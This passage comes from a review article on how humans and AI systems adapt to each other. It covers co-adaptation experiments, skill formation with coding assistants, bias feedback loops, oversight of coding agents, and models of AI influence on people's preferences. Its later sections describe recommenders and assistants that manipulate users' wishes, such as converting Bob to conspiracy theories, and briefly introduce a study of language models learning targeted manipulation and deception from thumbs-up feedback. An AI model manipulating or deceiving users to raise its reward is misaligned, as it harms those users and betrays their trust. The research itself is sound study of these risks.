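The first term is small when the pair does well at the navigation task. *L*<sub>code</sub> penalises the partners for sending more information than they need, which favours a simple code. They have to work out the meaning of its symbols for themselves. *L*<sub>gap</sub> measures how much the two networks' internal representations differ after a learned mapping has translated between them. *L*<sub>teach</sub> penalises the use of an instructor, a separate component that can teach the partners. The weights *β*, *μ* and *κ* set how much the last three terms count.

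The two remaining terms limit how far each partner may drift. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Here it compares a partner's present policy *π* with the policy *π*₀ it started from:

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

Imagine a partner that at first turns left half the time at a certain junction. If it comes to turn left 60% of the time, the divergence is about 0.02, and if it comes to turn left 90% of the time, it is about 0.37. With a budget *τ* of 0.1, the first change would be acceptable and the second too large. Training enforces the budget by adjusting the weight *λ* after every round, where *c* is a small constant:

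$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + c\,(\text{KL} - \tau)\big)$$

While a partner is over budget, *λ* keeps growing, and so does the penalty on drift. Once the partner is back under budget, *λ* shrinks towards zero and small changes carry no penalty. The AI and the human each have their own budget, so a designer could in principle let the AI change a lot and the human hardly at all.

This way of limiting how much an AI system may change a person works only on software, because the penalty applies to the stand-in for the human during training. A real user can't be trained with a penalty for changing too much, so a designer would have to estimate how far the user's behaviour had moved and restrain the AI instead. The divergence also measures only the size of a change, so it might be the same for a programmer who starts testing the AI's code and one who stops.

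#### How much the results show

BiCA succeeded in 85.5% of navigation episodes, compared with 70.3% for a baseline in which only one side adapts. Li and Song take this as a reason to stop treating human cognition as a fixed constraint. They also report that codes the two partners developed themselves beat handcrafted ones by 84%, and that the system was 23% more robust in conditions that differed from its training.

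Li and Song's "human" is a neural network, a limitation they acknowledge along with the simple grid and short episodes of at most 80 steps. A network adapts whenever it is trained to, whereas most of the people who had once got their way with HERB saw no reason to change the next time.

The baseline also lacks several of BiCA's components, so the comparison cannot show whether the 15-point gap comes from letting the human side adapt, the learned code, the instructor or some combination of these.

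BiCA scored 230% higher than the baseline on mutual adaptation, 332% higher on convergence of the code and 154% higher on similarity of representations. These comparisons are close to circular, because BiCA's training directly promotes all three, while the baseline's one-way training keeps one side fixed. They confirm that the mechanism operates, but only the success rate is evidence of whether it helps.

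Li and Song tried to find out which parts of the system matter with an ablation study, which changes parts one at a time. The best of its fifteen variants succeeded in only 15.6% of episodes, compared with 85.5% for the unmodified system. Most of the variants make modest changes, such as a larger network or a looser budget, so it's hard to see why all of them would lower success so much, and the study doesn't settle which parts matter.

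The appendix does not explain the difference. It says that the variants ran in the same environment and with the same time limit as the main experiments, and it lists no result for the unmodified system for comparison. It describes 100 episodes for each of five random seeds, or 500 per variant. But every overall success rate in its table is a multiple of 1/32, which fits a test of 32 episodes and is impossible with 500. If 32 is right, the best result is five successes, shared by four variants, including both the one with a high "temperature" (more randomness in the code) and the one with a low temperature. Two of the alignment measures are exactly 0.500 for all four variants that alter the representation gap or the instructor's cost, which looks more like a default value than a measurement.

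Shorter training might explain the low scores, but the appendix doesn't mention it. Until someone reruns the experiment, the ablation can't show which part of BiCA is responsible for its results, and it also casts some doubt on the headline figure.

Another reason for caution is that networks that learn together may not work well with new partners. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents jointly in a version of Overcooked, a cooking game used to study teamwork. Each agent succeeded in every episode with its training partner, but in only 18.75% of episodes with new partners. The pairs had developed private signals, so even two agents that had settled on the same recipe often failed to cook it together. BiCA's AI and its artificial human also learn a code together, which a real person would not know at first.

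### Experiments with people

Experiments on two-way adaptation with real participants are still uncommon. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of 50 works, classes seven as mutual. Only the AI adapts in 8, only people adapt in 12, and the other 23 are one-off designs in which nobody adapts. The review found almost no tests of whether continued adaptation improves a team over time. Kumar and colleagues had classed 84% of the studies they examined as two-way, but they searched for mutual adaptation and excluded work in which only the agent adapts.

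Biswas and colleagues designed their training method to keep agents from developing private signals. They began with simple agents that each follow a fixed recipe and ignore their partner. A second group learned to adapt to those agents, and a final agent then learned to work with the second group. The earlier agents stayed frozen at each stage, so they could not develop private signals with the agents being trained. The second group learned to wait and see what a partner was cooking, so the final agent learned to take the lead.

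The new agent, trained this way, succeeded 82% of the time with adaptive partners it had not encountered before, compared with 63% for the same design trained in the usual way. Five other designs, also trained in the usual way, succeeded about 95% of the time with static partners but 35% to 56% of the time with adaptive ones.

Twenty-five people then each played two rounds of five 40-second episodes with this agent and two with its strongest rival, without being able to talk to either. Teams with the new agent delivered the dish in 79.6% of episodes, against 52.0% for teams with the rival (p = 0.024). Teams with the new agent also improved over the course of a round, while the others' results stayed flat. Participants rated the new agent as more adaptive, 4.4 against 2.6 on a seven-point scale. This is better evidence than BiCA's that training for mutual adaptation helps real people, although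 the sample is small and the task only requires agreeing on one of three salads.

Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI*, looked at something closer to shared understanding. A person and an AI had to sort ten images into up to three categories by taking turns to suggest a name for each. The person saw the images in grey and the AI received only their colour values, so neither could sort them reliably alone. When the person proposed a name *s*\*, the AI compared it with the name *s* it was already using and accepted with probability

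$$r = \min\left(1, \frac{P(c \mid s^*)}{P(c \mid s)}\right)$$

where *c* is the category in which the AI had privately placed the image. It always accepts a name that fits its own category at least as well as the old one. If the new name fits half as well, it accepts half the time.

The researchers assigned the 69 participants in the analysis to this AI, which weighed each suggestion, to one that accepted every suggestion or to one that rejected them all. After 200 suggestions, they compared each AI's names with those that the two partners' combined information would support. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.77 for the AI that weighed suggestions, 0.72 for the one that always accepted and 0.47 for the one that always rejected. The AI that always rejected was clearly worse, but the difference between the other two was not statistically significant, and neither were any of the differences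 on the human side. The experiment therefore doesn't show that two-way adjustment beats one-way adjustment.

It did find that people behave roughly as the rule predicts. Participants accepted about 20% of the AI's suggestions when the rule predicted certain rejection and about 85% when it predicted certain acceptance. Okumura and colleagues add that agreeing on names for coloured shapes does not establish alignment of values or goals.

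That limit applies to all these models, since each fixes in advance what counts as success. *Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework in which human values change in response to what agents do, but it is so far a research plan.

| Model | What changes on the human side | What changes on the AI side | What stays fixed | Who played the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
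| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | actions, chosen partly to teach | its estimate of the reward, and the actions based on it | what the human wants | a program; real players in the later Minecraft study |
| Human-robot mutual adaptation | the strategy, with probability *α* | its estimate of *α*, and its own strategy | *α* itself, and which strategy counts as better | online participants |
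| Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment | the policy, within a drift budget, and the use of the code | the policy, within its own budget, the code and the teaching | the navigation task and both budgets | a neural network |
| NestRL | the choice of recipe | the choice of recipe, in response to play so far | the recipes and the reward | 25 participants |
| Naming game | names and categories | names and its own model of the categories | the images and the AI's rule for accepting names | 69 participants |

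## How people change when they work with AI

Professional Go players have had years to adapt to AI, while people who carried a table with HERB or chose a salad in Overcooked had a few minutes. Go archives also record professionals' moves from long before a program could beat them.

### Skill and strategy

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol, and other superhuman Go programs followed in 2017. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, looked for the effect on human play in 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each move they had a later superhuman program, KataGo, choose its own move in the same position. They then compared the chances of winning, *W*, after the two moves:

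$$\text{decision quality} = 100\% - (W_{\text{AI}} - W_{\text{human}})$$

If KataGo's move would give a 55% chance of winning and the player's move 52%, the player scores 97%.

The average quality of players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–17. Players also began to depart earlier in the game from sequences that had been played before. The first move to do so in each game used to be about 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. These novel moves then improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which narrowed the gap to 0.09 points.

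Memorising the programs' moves is unlikely to explain all of the players' improvement. Quality also rose among the 60% or so of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's line. It rose among moves 21 to 50 as well, by which point almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before. This evidence can't establish the cause, because the programs became available to the whole profession and left no comparison group. Shin and colleagues also leave open whether novelty produced the better play or only accompanied it. Still, a jump after six flat decades is hard to explain without the programs, and it appeared in games that people played without help.

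Go players worked out for themselves what the programs had to teach. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract the lessons from inside a program. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system from 2017, learned chess by playing against itself. When it considers a move, it explores several continuations and picks one. The researchers looked for a direction *v* in the network's internal activity *z* that scores the chosen continuation (+) at least as high as a rejected one (−) at every step *t*:

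$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t$$

Minimising the sum of the sizes of *v*'s entries keeps most of them at zero, so that *v* captures mostly one idea. The team treated each direction as a candidate concept. They discarded 97.6% of the candidates because a weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn enough from them. They then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because human games already seemed to contain those concepts.

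Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so White could later give up the queen and still come out ahead.

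The four grandmasters together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 out of 12 to 5 and another only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. A "correct" answer meant AlphaZero's move, and no group practised without seeing the solutions, so some of the gain may come from learning to expect strange moves. The preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), adds that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then played something more familiar. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, which seems right because they tested only four people and did not follow their later games.

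#### Learning to code with an assistant

Go and chess players study with AI to play better without it, while programmers mostly use it to get work done. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how this kind of use affects learning. They did the study at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. (Judy Hanwen Shen is not Hua Shen, who works on bidirectional alignment.)

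The participants were 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and were told to work as fast as they could. Half had a chat assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

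In Anthropic's summary of the trial, participants averaged 50% with AI and 67% without (p = 0.01). The paper reports a difference in means of 4.15 points out of 27, which is a slightly smaller gap of about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone. More than half of the participants reported at least seven years of coding experience, though Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. The AI group scored lower at every level of experience.

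The averages hide large differences in how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six patterns:

| What participants asked the AI to do | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Answer a question or two, then write all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Find and fix bugs, repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
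| Explain concepts only | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Write code and explain it | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Write code, then answer questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The seven participants who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the people without AI and finished a little sooner. But participants chose how they worked, so those who asked good questions may already have been better learners. The best score in the table also comes from only two people.

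The quiz also came minutes after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later. Participants used GPT-4o, which is an old model by now, and had to compose their own questions. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents, which need fewer questions from the user, to harm learning more, but they did not test one. Their pilots suggest that using AI has become a strong habit. In the first, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings.

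Larger datasets have not settled how people change when they work with AI. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that usage records show people applying skills they already have and can't be used to tell whether they are becoming more capable on their own. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer cohorts of learners practise in a style consistent with AI help. The shift came from new learners joining, not from established users changing how they practise, and the comparison doesn't establish that AI caused it.

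### Judgement

People can also adopt an AI system's mistakes. Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, in experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first experiment, 50 people saw arrays of 12 faces, each array for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

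The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. To find out why it exaggerated the bias, they retrained it on two artificial sets of labels, each with 53% marked "more sad". When the labels were otherwise accurate, the network reproduced the three-point bias exactly. When the labels were random, it answered "more sad" for every array, because random labels contain no information about the faces and the best strategy is to always guess the more common answer. Human judgements of briefly glimpsed faces fall somewhere between the accurate labels and the random ones.

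A new group of 50 people then did the task with the network as a partner. They answered, saw the network's answer, and could change their own. The important measure is their first answer to each array, given before they saw the network's. These first answers became more biased over six blocks of trials. Other groups had human partners, or a partner that the researchers had mislabelled.

| Actual partner | What participants believed | Switched when the partner disagreed | First answers of "more sad", first to last block |
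|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| AI | a person | 17% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| people | AI | 32% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| people | people | 11% | no trend, 51.5% on average |

The label mostly determined whether people deferred at the time, because they deferred to any source they believed was an AI. Both the label and the content of the answers had a lasting effect on people's own judgement.

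The same kind of learning can improve judgement. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were moving to the right. After they worked with an algorithm that was always correct, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their estimates by two points. The two algorithms had equal influence relative to participants' starting points, but participants believed the accurate one had influenced them more.

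A third experiment used the image generator Stable Diffusion, which drew white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing such pictures, participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. A control group that looked at fractals showed no such rise.

Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but their experiments cover only one cycle, from people to AI and back to people. They did not train a second network on the newly biased answers or measure how long the bias lasted. The systems they used are also old or very simple, and the dot algorithms were fixed formulas. Newer research uses chatbots. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and others, in which chatbots that flattered people made them less willing to take responsibility and repair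 a quarrel, and increased their trust in the chatbot.

### Behaviour towards AI learners and partners

The people whose answers trained the network in Glickman and Sharot's first experiment were just doing a task, but people who know they are training an AI may act differently. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) tested this in five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept, or reject and leave both with nothing. Participants who knew that their choices would train an AI proposer rejected more unfair offers. They gave up money to teach it fairness, even when they would not benefit from the training themselves. They continued to reject more unfair offers in a later session that did not train an AI.

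Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted this teaching behaviour in their game between a human and a robot. It is a problem for developers who treat choices as a direct record of preferences, because a system that learned from these rejections would overestimate how much people will normally pay to punish an unfair offer. The training also changed the people who did it, since the habit persisted.

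Believing that a partner is an AI also affects cooperation. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), people facing an AI partner made choices that lowered payoffs in all five games tested, including games of trust and coordination. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), a human expert secretly controlled a teammate presented as an AI. Teams with this teammate did worse than all-human teams, though not significantly so on easy tasks, and benefited less from experience. Since the "AI" was really a skilled person, the belief itself seems to explain part of the gap in performance.

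### Oversight habits

People who work with coding agents are adapting to a new kind of system, one that reads and edits files and runs commands by itself. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, asks for permission before each action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how users' oversight of the agent changes with experience. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on the study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

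One reading is that people move from checking each step to watching the overall work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That could be an improvement, because someone who approves forty file edits for the TODO app one by one may pay less attention to each than someone who lets the agent work and stops it when it starts deleting things. But the rise in interruptions may be partly because users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing permission, while users with automatic approval can stop it only by interrupting.

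The comparison also follows an unusual group. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the study's publication in February 2026 averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent had presumably stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions. The Greek Courier's repost of the study includes a further caveat that some users may only be setting up the product the way they like it as they get to know it.

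Manual approval may not involve much checking either. *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026), a blog post that draws on Anthropic's data, reports that users approved 97% of requests to run a single command, and it calls the approval dialogs rubber stamps. But the approval rate alone can't show that, because a careful user would also approve 97% of the commands if that many were harmless. To tell whether users are checking, we would need to know how many harmful commands they approve and how that changes as they gain experience.

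Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to about 12 actions when the model rated the user as an expert in the task, and about five when it rated the user as a novice. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher.

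Expertise here means knowing the subject, so an accountant who understands reconciliation rules can count as an expert without being able to program. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. This suggests that a person can direct an agent well without the coding skills that Shen and Tamkin tested. However, the classifiers inferred both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a user who states clearly what they want and confirms when they get it may score higher on both. Anthropic also couldn't see whether the code worked after the session. Finally, the study doesn't show whether users are getting better or worse at reviewing the agent's work. Reviewing depends partly on debugging, the skill that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's trial.

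### Updates that break a user's mental model

To oversee a system without checking all its output, people need some idea of where it makes mistakes. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, call this idea the user's mental model and show how a software update can make it false. In their example, a doctor uses a program that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients, and she has stopped checking those predictions. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients.

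They tested the idea in an online game. Workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Workers could instead have the answer computed reliably, but earned nothing for it. Always accepting the advice earned nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

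Suppose a worker has learned this perfectly and computes the answer for exactly the 20 objects in every 100 that Marvin gets wrong. An update then raises Marvin's accuracy to 85%. The game's payoffs give the following earnings, if all the errors after an incompatible update fall on objects the worker used to trust:

| Marvin's version | What the worker does | Earnings per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|
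| Old, 20 errors | computes those 20 | $3.20 |
| Updated, 15 errors, all among the old 20 | keeps the old rule | $3.20 |
| Updated, 15 errors, all on other objects | keeps the old rule | $0.20 |
| Updated, 15 errors, in either place | learns the new rule | $3.40 |

In the third row, the worker still computes 20 answers that Marvin now gets right, earns $2.60 by accepting 65 correct answers, and loses $2.40 by accepting 15 wrong ones. This leaves $0.20, so the team has lost nearly all its earnings even though the AI is better.

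The real workers played 150 rounds, with the update halfway through. Those who got an incompatible update did worse than workers who got no update, even though their version of Marvin was more accurate. A compatible update improved results. Performance settled again as workers learned the new pattern, so the worse results were partly due to relearning. In a hospital, worse decisions during that period would harm patients.

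Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases both versions get right}}{\text{cases the old version got right}}$$

In the third row this is 65/80, or 81%. When they trained ordinary classifiers on 200 examples and then retrained them on 5,000, scores for predicting reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital ranged from 40% to 76%, although overall performance rose every time. Their remedy adds a penalty to the usual training loss *L*:

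$$L_c = L + \lambda_c D$$

Here *D* is the new version's loss on only the examples that the old version got right, and *λ*<sub>c</sub> sets the weight of this term. Developers could gain some compatibility this way while giving up little accuracy, but high compatibility required giving up much more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapted the penalty to individual users, since an error matters more to someone who relies on the system for that kind of case.

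This research predates today's chatbots, and the errors it studied were unusually easy to describe, such as "blue squares". No user can summarize a language model's mistakes that simply. The problem may therefore be worse with language models, because a mental model that took months to build is harder to replace. A person who has learned that an assistant builds TODO apps that lose their lists will test for that after every change, and may miss that the updated assistant's apps save the list but get the due dates wrong.

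An AI's explanations can mislead the people who work with it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), an experiment with more than 1,500 participants, found that explanations made teams more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, with almost no net gain in accuracy.

### Which changes helped

People gained most clearly when they did the task themselves and used AI to see how they could have done it better. This held for Go players and, more tentatively, for the grandmasters. Working with an accurate algorithm also improved people's own estimates of the dots. The clearest harm came from biased systems, whose errors people picked up without realizing how much, and from updates that moved errors to places users had stopped checking.

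AI's effect on novices learning a new skill seems to have depended on how they used it. The programmers who asked it for explanations learned about as much as those without AI, while those who had it write or debug their code learned much less. The change in oversight habits is harder to judge, because Anthropic's figures show how often people intervene but not whether they intervene when it matters.

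Most of these studies measured skill, judgement or routine. Only the ultimatum game study came close to measuring values, and its participants may have already wanted fairness and only become more willing to give up money for it.

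## When AI changes what people want

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore those instructions and order her fast food. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) uses this example to ask whether the assistant should follow her earlier or her later request. In a harder version, the developer trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging healthy habits. Alice goes on eating badly, stops feeling guilty about it, and is truly satisfied.

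The assistant has met Alice's wishes by changing them to be easier to meet, a loophole that Kirk and colleagues warned about. One-way alignment can't describe what went wrong, because it only requires that her wishes be met.

### A model in which wishes can change

Carroll and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step and collects rewards. It has a single reward function, which never changes. Their extension, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has a whole family of them:

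$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

*S* and *A* again stand for the possible states of the world and the AI's possible actions. *Θ* is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in. A cognitive state *θ* includes everything that affects how the person judges events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, and has its own reward function *R*<sub>θ</sub>. The transition function *T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*) gives the probability of the next world state and cognitive state, so one action by the AI can change both.

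In the office-supplies game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, *θ* stood for what the human wanted and stayed the same throughout. In this model, *θ* can change at every step, and one version of a person can judge what happens to another. This is realistic, since a sober man can have firm views on whether his friends should give him his car keys when he is drunk, and may disagree once he is.

Carroll and colleagues call such disagreements normative ambiguity. A policy is optimal for a given *θ* if it has the highest expected total reward when *R*<sub>θ</sub> scores every step. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal for every *θ* the person could reach.

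To say that an AI influenced someone, we also need to know how the person would have changed without it. The model therefore includes a policy of inaction, π<sub>noop</sub>, under which the AI never does anything. A policy π influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the sequence of cognitive states they go through:

$$P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

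*H* is the horizon, the number of steps the AI takes into account. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it influences the person. Influence counts even when it is a side effect, so an AI can influence people even if nothing in its training rewards it for doing so.

This definition is deliberately neutral, so a good teacher also influences pupils in this sense. It requires somebody to decide what counts as inaction, which isn't always obvious because a news feed, for example, has to show something. In one of their examples, Carroll and colleagues treat a feed of ordinary news as inaction and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

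### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it then leaves him alone, he goes back to his old self. The two versions of Bob score the system's actions as follows.

| Who is judging | The AI leaves Bob alone | The AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
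| Bob as he was | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Now suppose we score each step by what Bob thinks of it at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, and recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning do something similar when they count clicks as reward. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because Bob isn't yet a conspiracy theorist when he sees it. After that he is, and each further one scores 100.

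| Steps | Total if the AI always leaves Bob alone | Total if it always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

When the horizon is three steps or longer, the best policy is to convert Bob into a conspiracy theorist. But the original Bob would score conversion at −300 over three steps and being left alone at 30, while the conspiracy theorist would score them at 300 and −300. No policy is best for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

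Even if these numbers are right, concluding that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist assumes that a point means the same to both versions of him and that adding up moments is the right way to assess a life. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. If the original Bob minds the change so much, he could give the first step a score low enough to outweigh all the later ones. But the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores in response, and the two could keep adjusting their scores forever.

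Real-time reward can even favour an action that every version of the person opposes. Suppose a person in their ordinary state rates inaction 5 and influence 0, and after being influenced rates inaction 25 and influence 20. Both versions prefer inaction by 5 points. Over two steps, inaction earns 5 + 5 = 10. Influencing the person first and then leaving them alone earns 0 + 25 = 25, because the influenced person scores the second step and rates both options 20 points higher.

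### The reluctant poet

One remedy is to score every step by what the person wanted at the start. This protects Bob if the developer reaches him before he encounters conspiracy theories, but it fails for Derek, a character whom Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't doing anything about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to become a poet, and he would then hate being one.

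If every step is scored by Derek's initial wishes, the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there. But once he is living that life, Derek scores it −10 per step. Living the life he asked for changes his wishes, so the assistant ends up changing them even though its objective refers only to his initial ones.

In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and he scores this situation −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so an assistant that serves his original wish will frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two, which he would originally have scored 0, but now that he is anxious he scores it −5.

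Serving people's initial preferences can also keep them from changing for the better. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences, the policy that best satisfies them is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he recovers. Asking him again every month may not help, since he will say he wants to stay as he is.

Carroll and colleagues class pushing Derek into poetry as undesirable, while accepting that readers may disagree. Their verdict is debatable, since plenty of people choose demanding lives that don't make them happy, and an assistant that quietly let someone's greatest ambition drop would not obviously be better aligned. But the example does show that doing what the person originally wanted is a substantive choice that also harms some people.

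### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. They differ mainly in whose wishes score each step.

| Objective | Whose wishes count | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person's at each step | favours turning people into versions of themselves who give higher scores |
| Final reward | the person's at the end | ignores all earlier objections, so converting Bob pays even with a horizon of one step |
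| Initial reward | the person's at the start | locks in early wishes, or serves them at the later person's expense |
| Natural-shifts reward | those the person would have had at each step without the AI | can't help people's wishes improve beyond that, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | the person's at each step, but the AI may not alter how they evolve | often leaves the AI little to do except nothing |
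| Myopic reward | the person's now, with a horizon of one step | makes the system less capable and still allows some influence |
| Privileged reward | those of one version, chosen as the correct one | somebody has to choose, and serving that version may still change the person into another |
| Unanimity, or "ParetoUD" | those of every version the person could become | often permits only inaction |

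Final reward has some appeal, because people often understand an experience better afterwards. It also resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, at least if each word of an answer counts as a step. The rater judges the answer after reading all of it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. If each full answer counts as one step, the same training looks more like myopic reward. Carroll and colleagues stress that these comparisons rest on simplifying assumptions, such as that the system can tell what cognitive state a person is in.

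Final reward can give strange results, as in Derek's case. The best policy under it is to keep him writing poetry until the last step and then leave him alone, presumably because he then goes back to admiring the poet's life and so approves of the years he hated.

Privileged reward would solve the problem if somebody could identify a person's true wishes, such as those they would have if they were calm and fully informed. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can. A developer would need a correct model of all of people's biases to infer what they truly want from what they say, and nobody can give a real person perfect information and then ask them.

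### Why changing the horizon doesn't help

Converting Bob brings more reward only from the third step, so a developer might train the recommender to look at most two steps ahead. That would protect Bob, but not the users in another of Carroll and colleagues' examples. In that example, clickbait brings more reward than real news at first, but then users become disillusioned and rate everything lower. A system that looks one step ahead always picks clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

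According to Carroll and colleagues, a longer horizon has three separate effects. It makes more kinds of influence possible, since some take many steps. It gives influence more time to become worthwhile, as with Bob. It also takes delayed downsides into account, as with clickbait. In one constructed case that combines these effects, inaction yields a reward of 1 per step, while influence yields −10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each time. Influence is the better choice only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait could therefore make some slower kind of influence worthwhile, such as building an addiction.

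They also prove a general result for situations with no randomness, in which the person has two possible states and can't return from the second. If the long-run average reward is higher after influence than it could be without it, then influence is optimal under real-time reward for any sufficiently long horizon, because the accumulating gain eventually exceeds the one-time loss of reward from influencing the person.

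Developers can even find it hard to tell how far ahead a system is optimizing. In 2016 YouTube's system picked one video at a time, but it chose each one by predicting how long the user would keep watching for the rest of the session. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company keeps retraining such a system on its own results, and the predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the best long-term policy. A developer could therefore believe that a system was optimizing only for the next video when it was effectively planning for the whole session.

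#### Training on simulated thumbs-up

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what training does with very short horizons, using conversations of only one or two rounds. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, talk to users simulated by language models. The simulated users gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then retrained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

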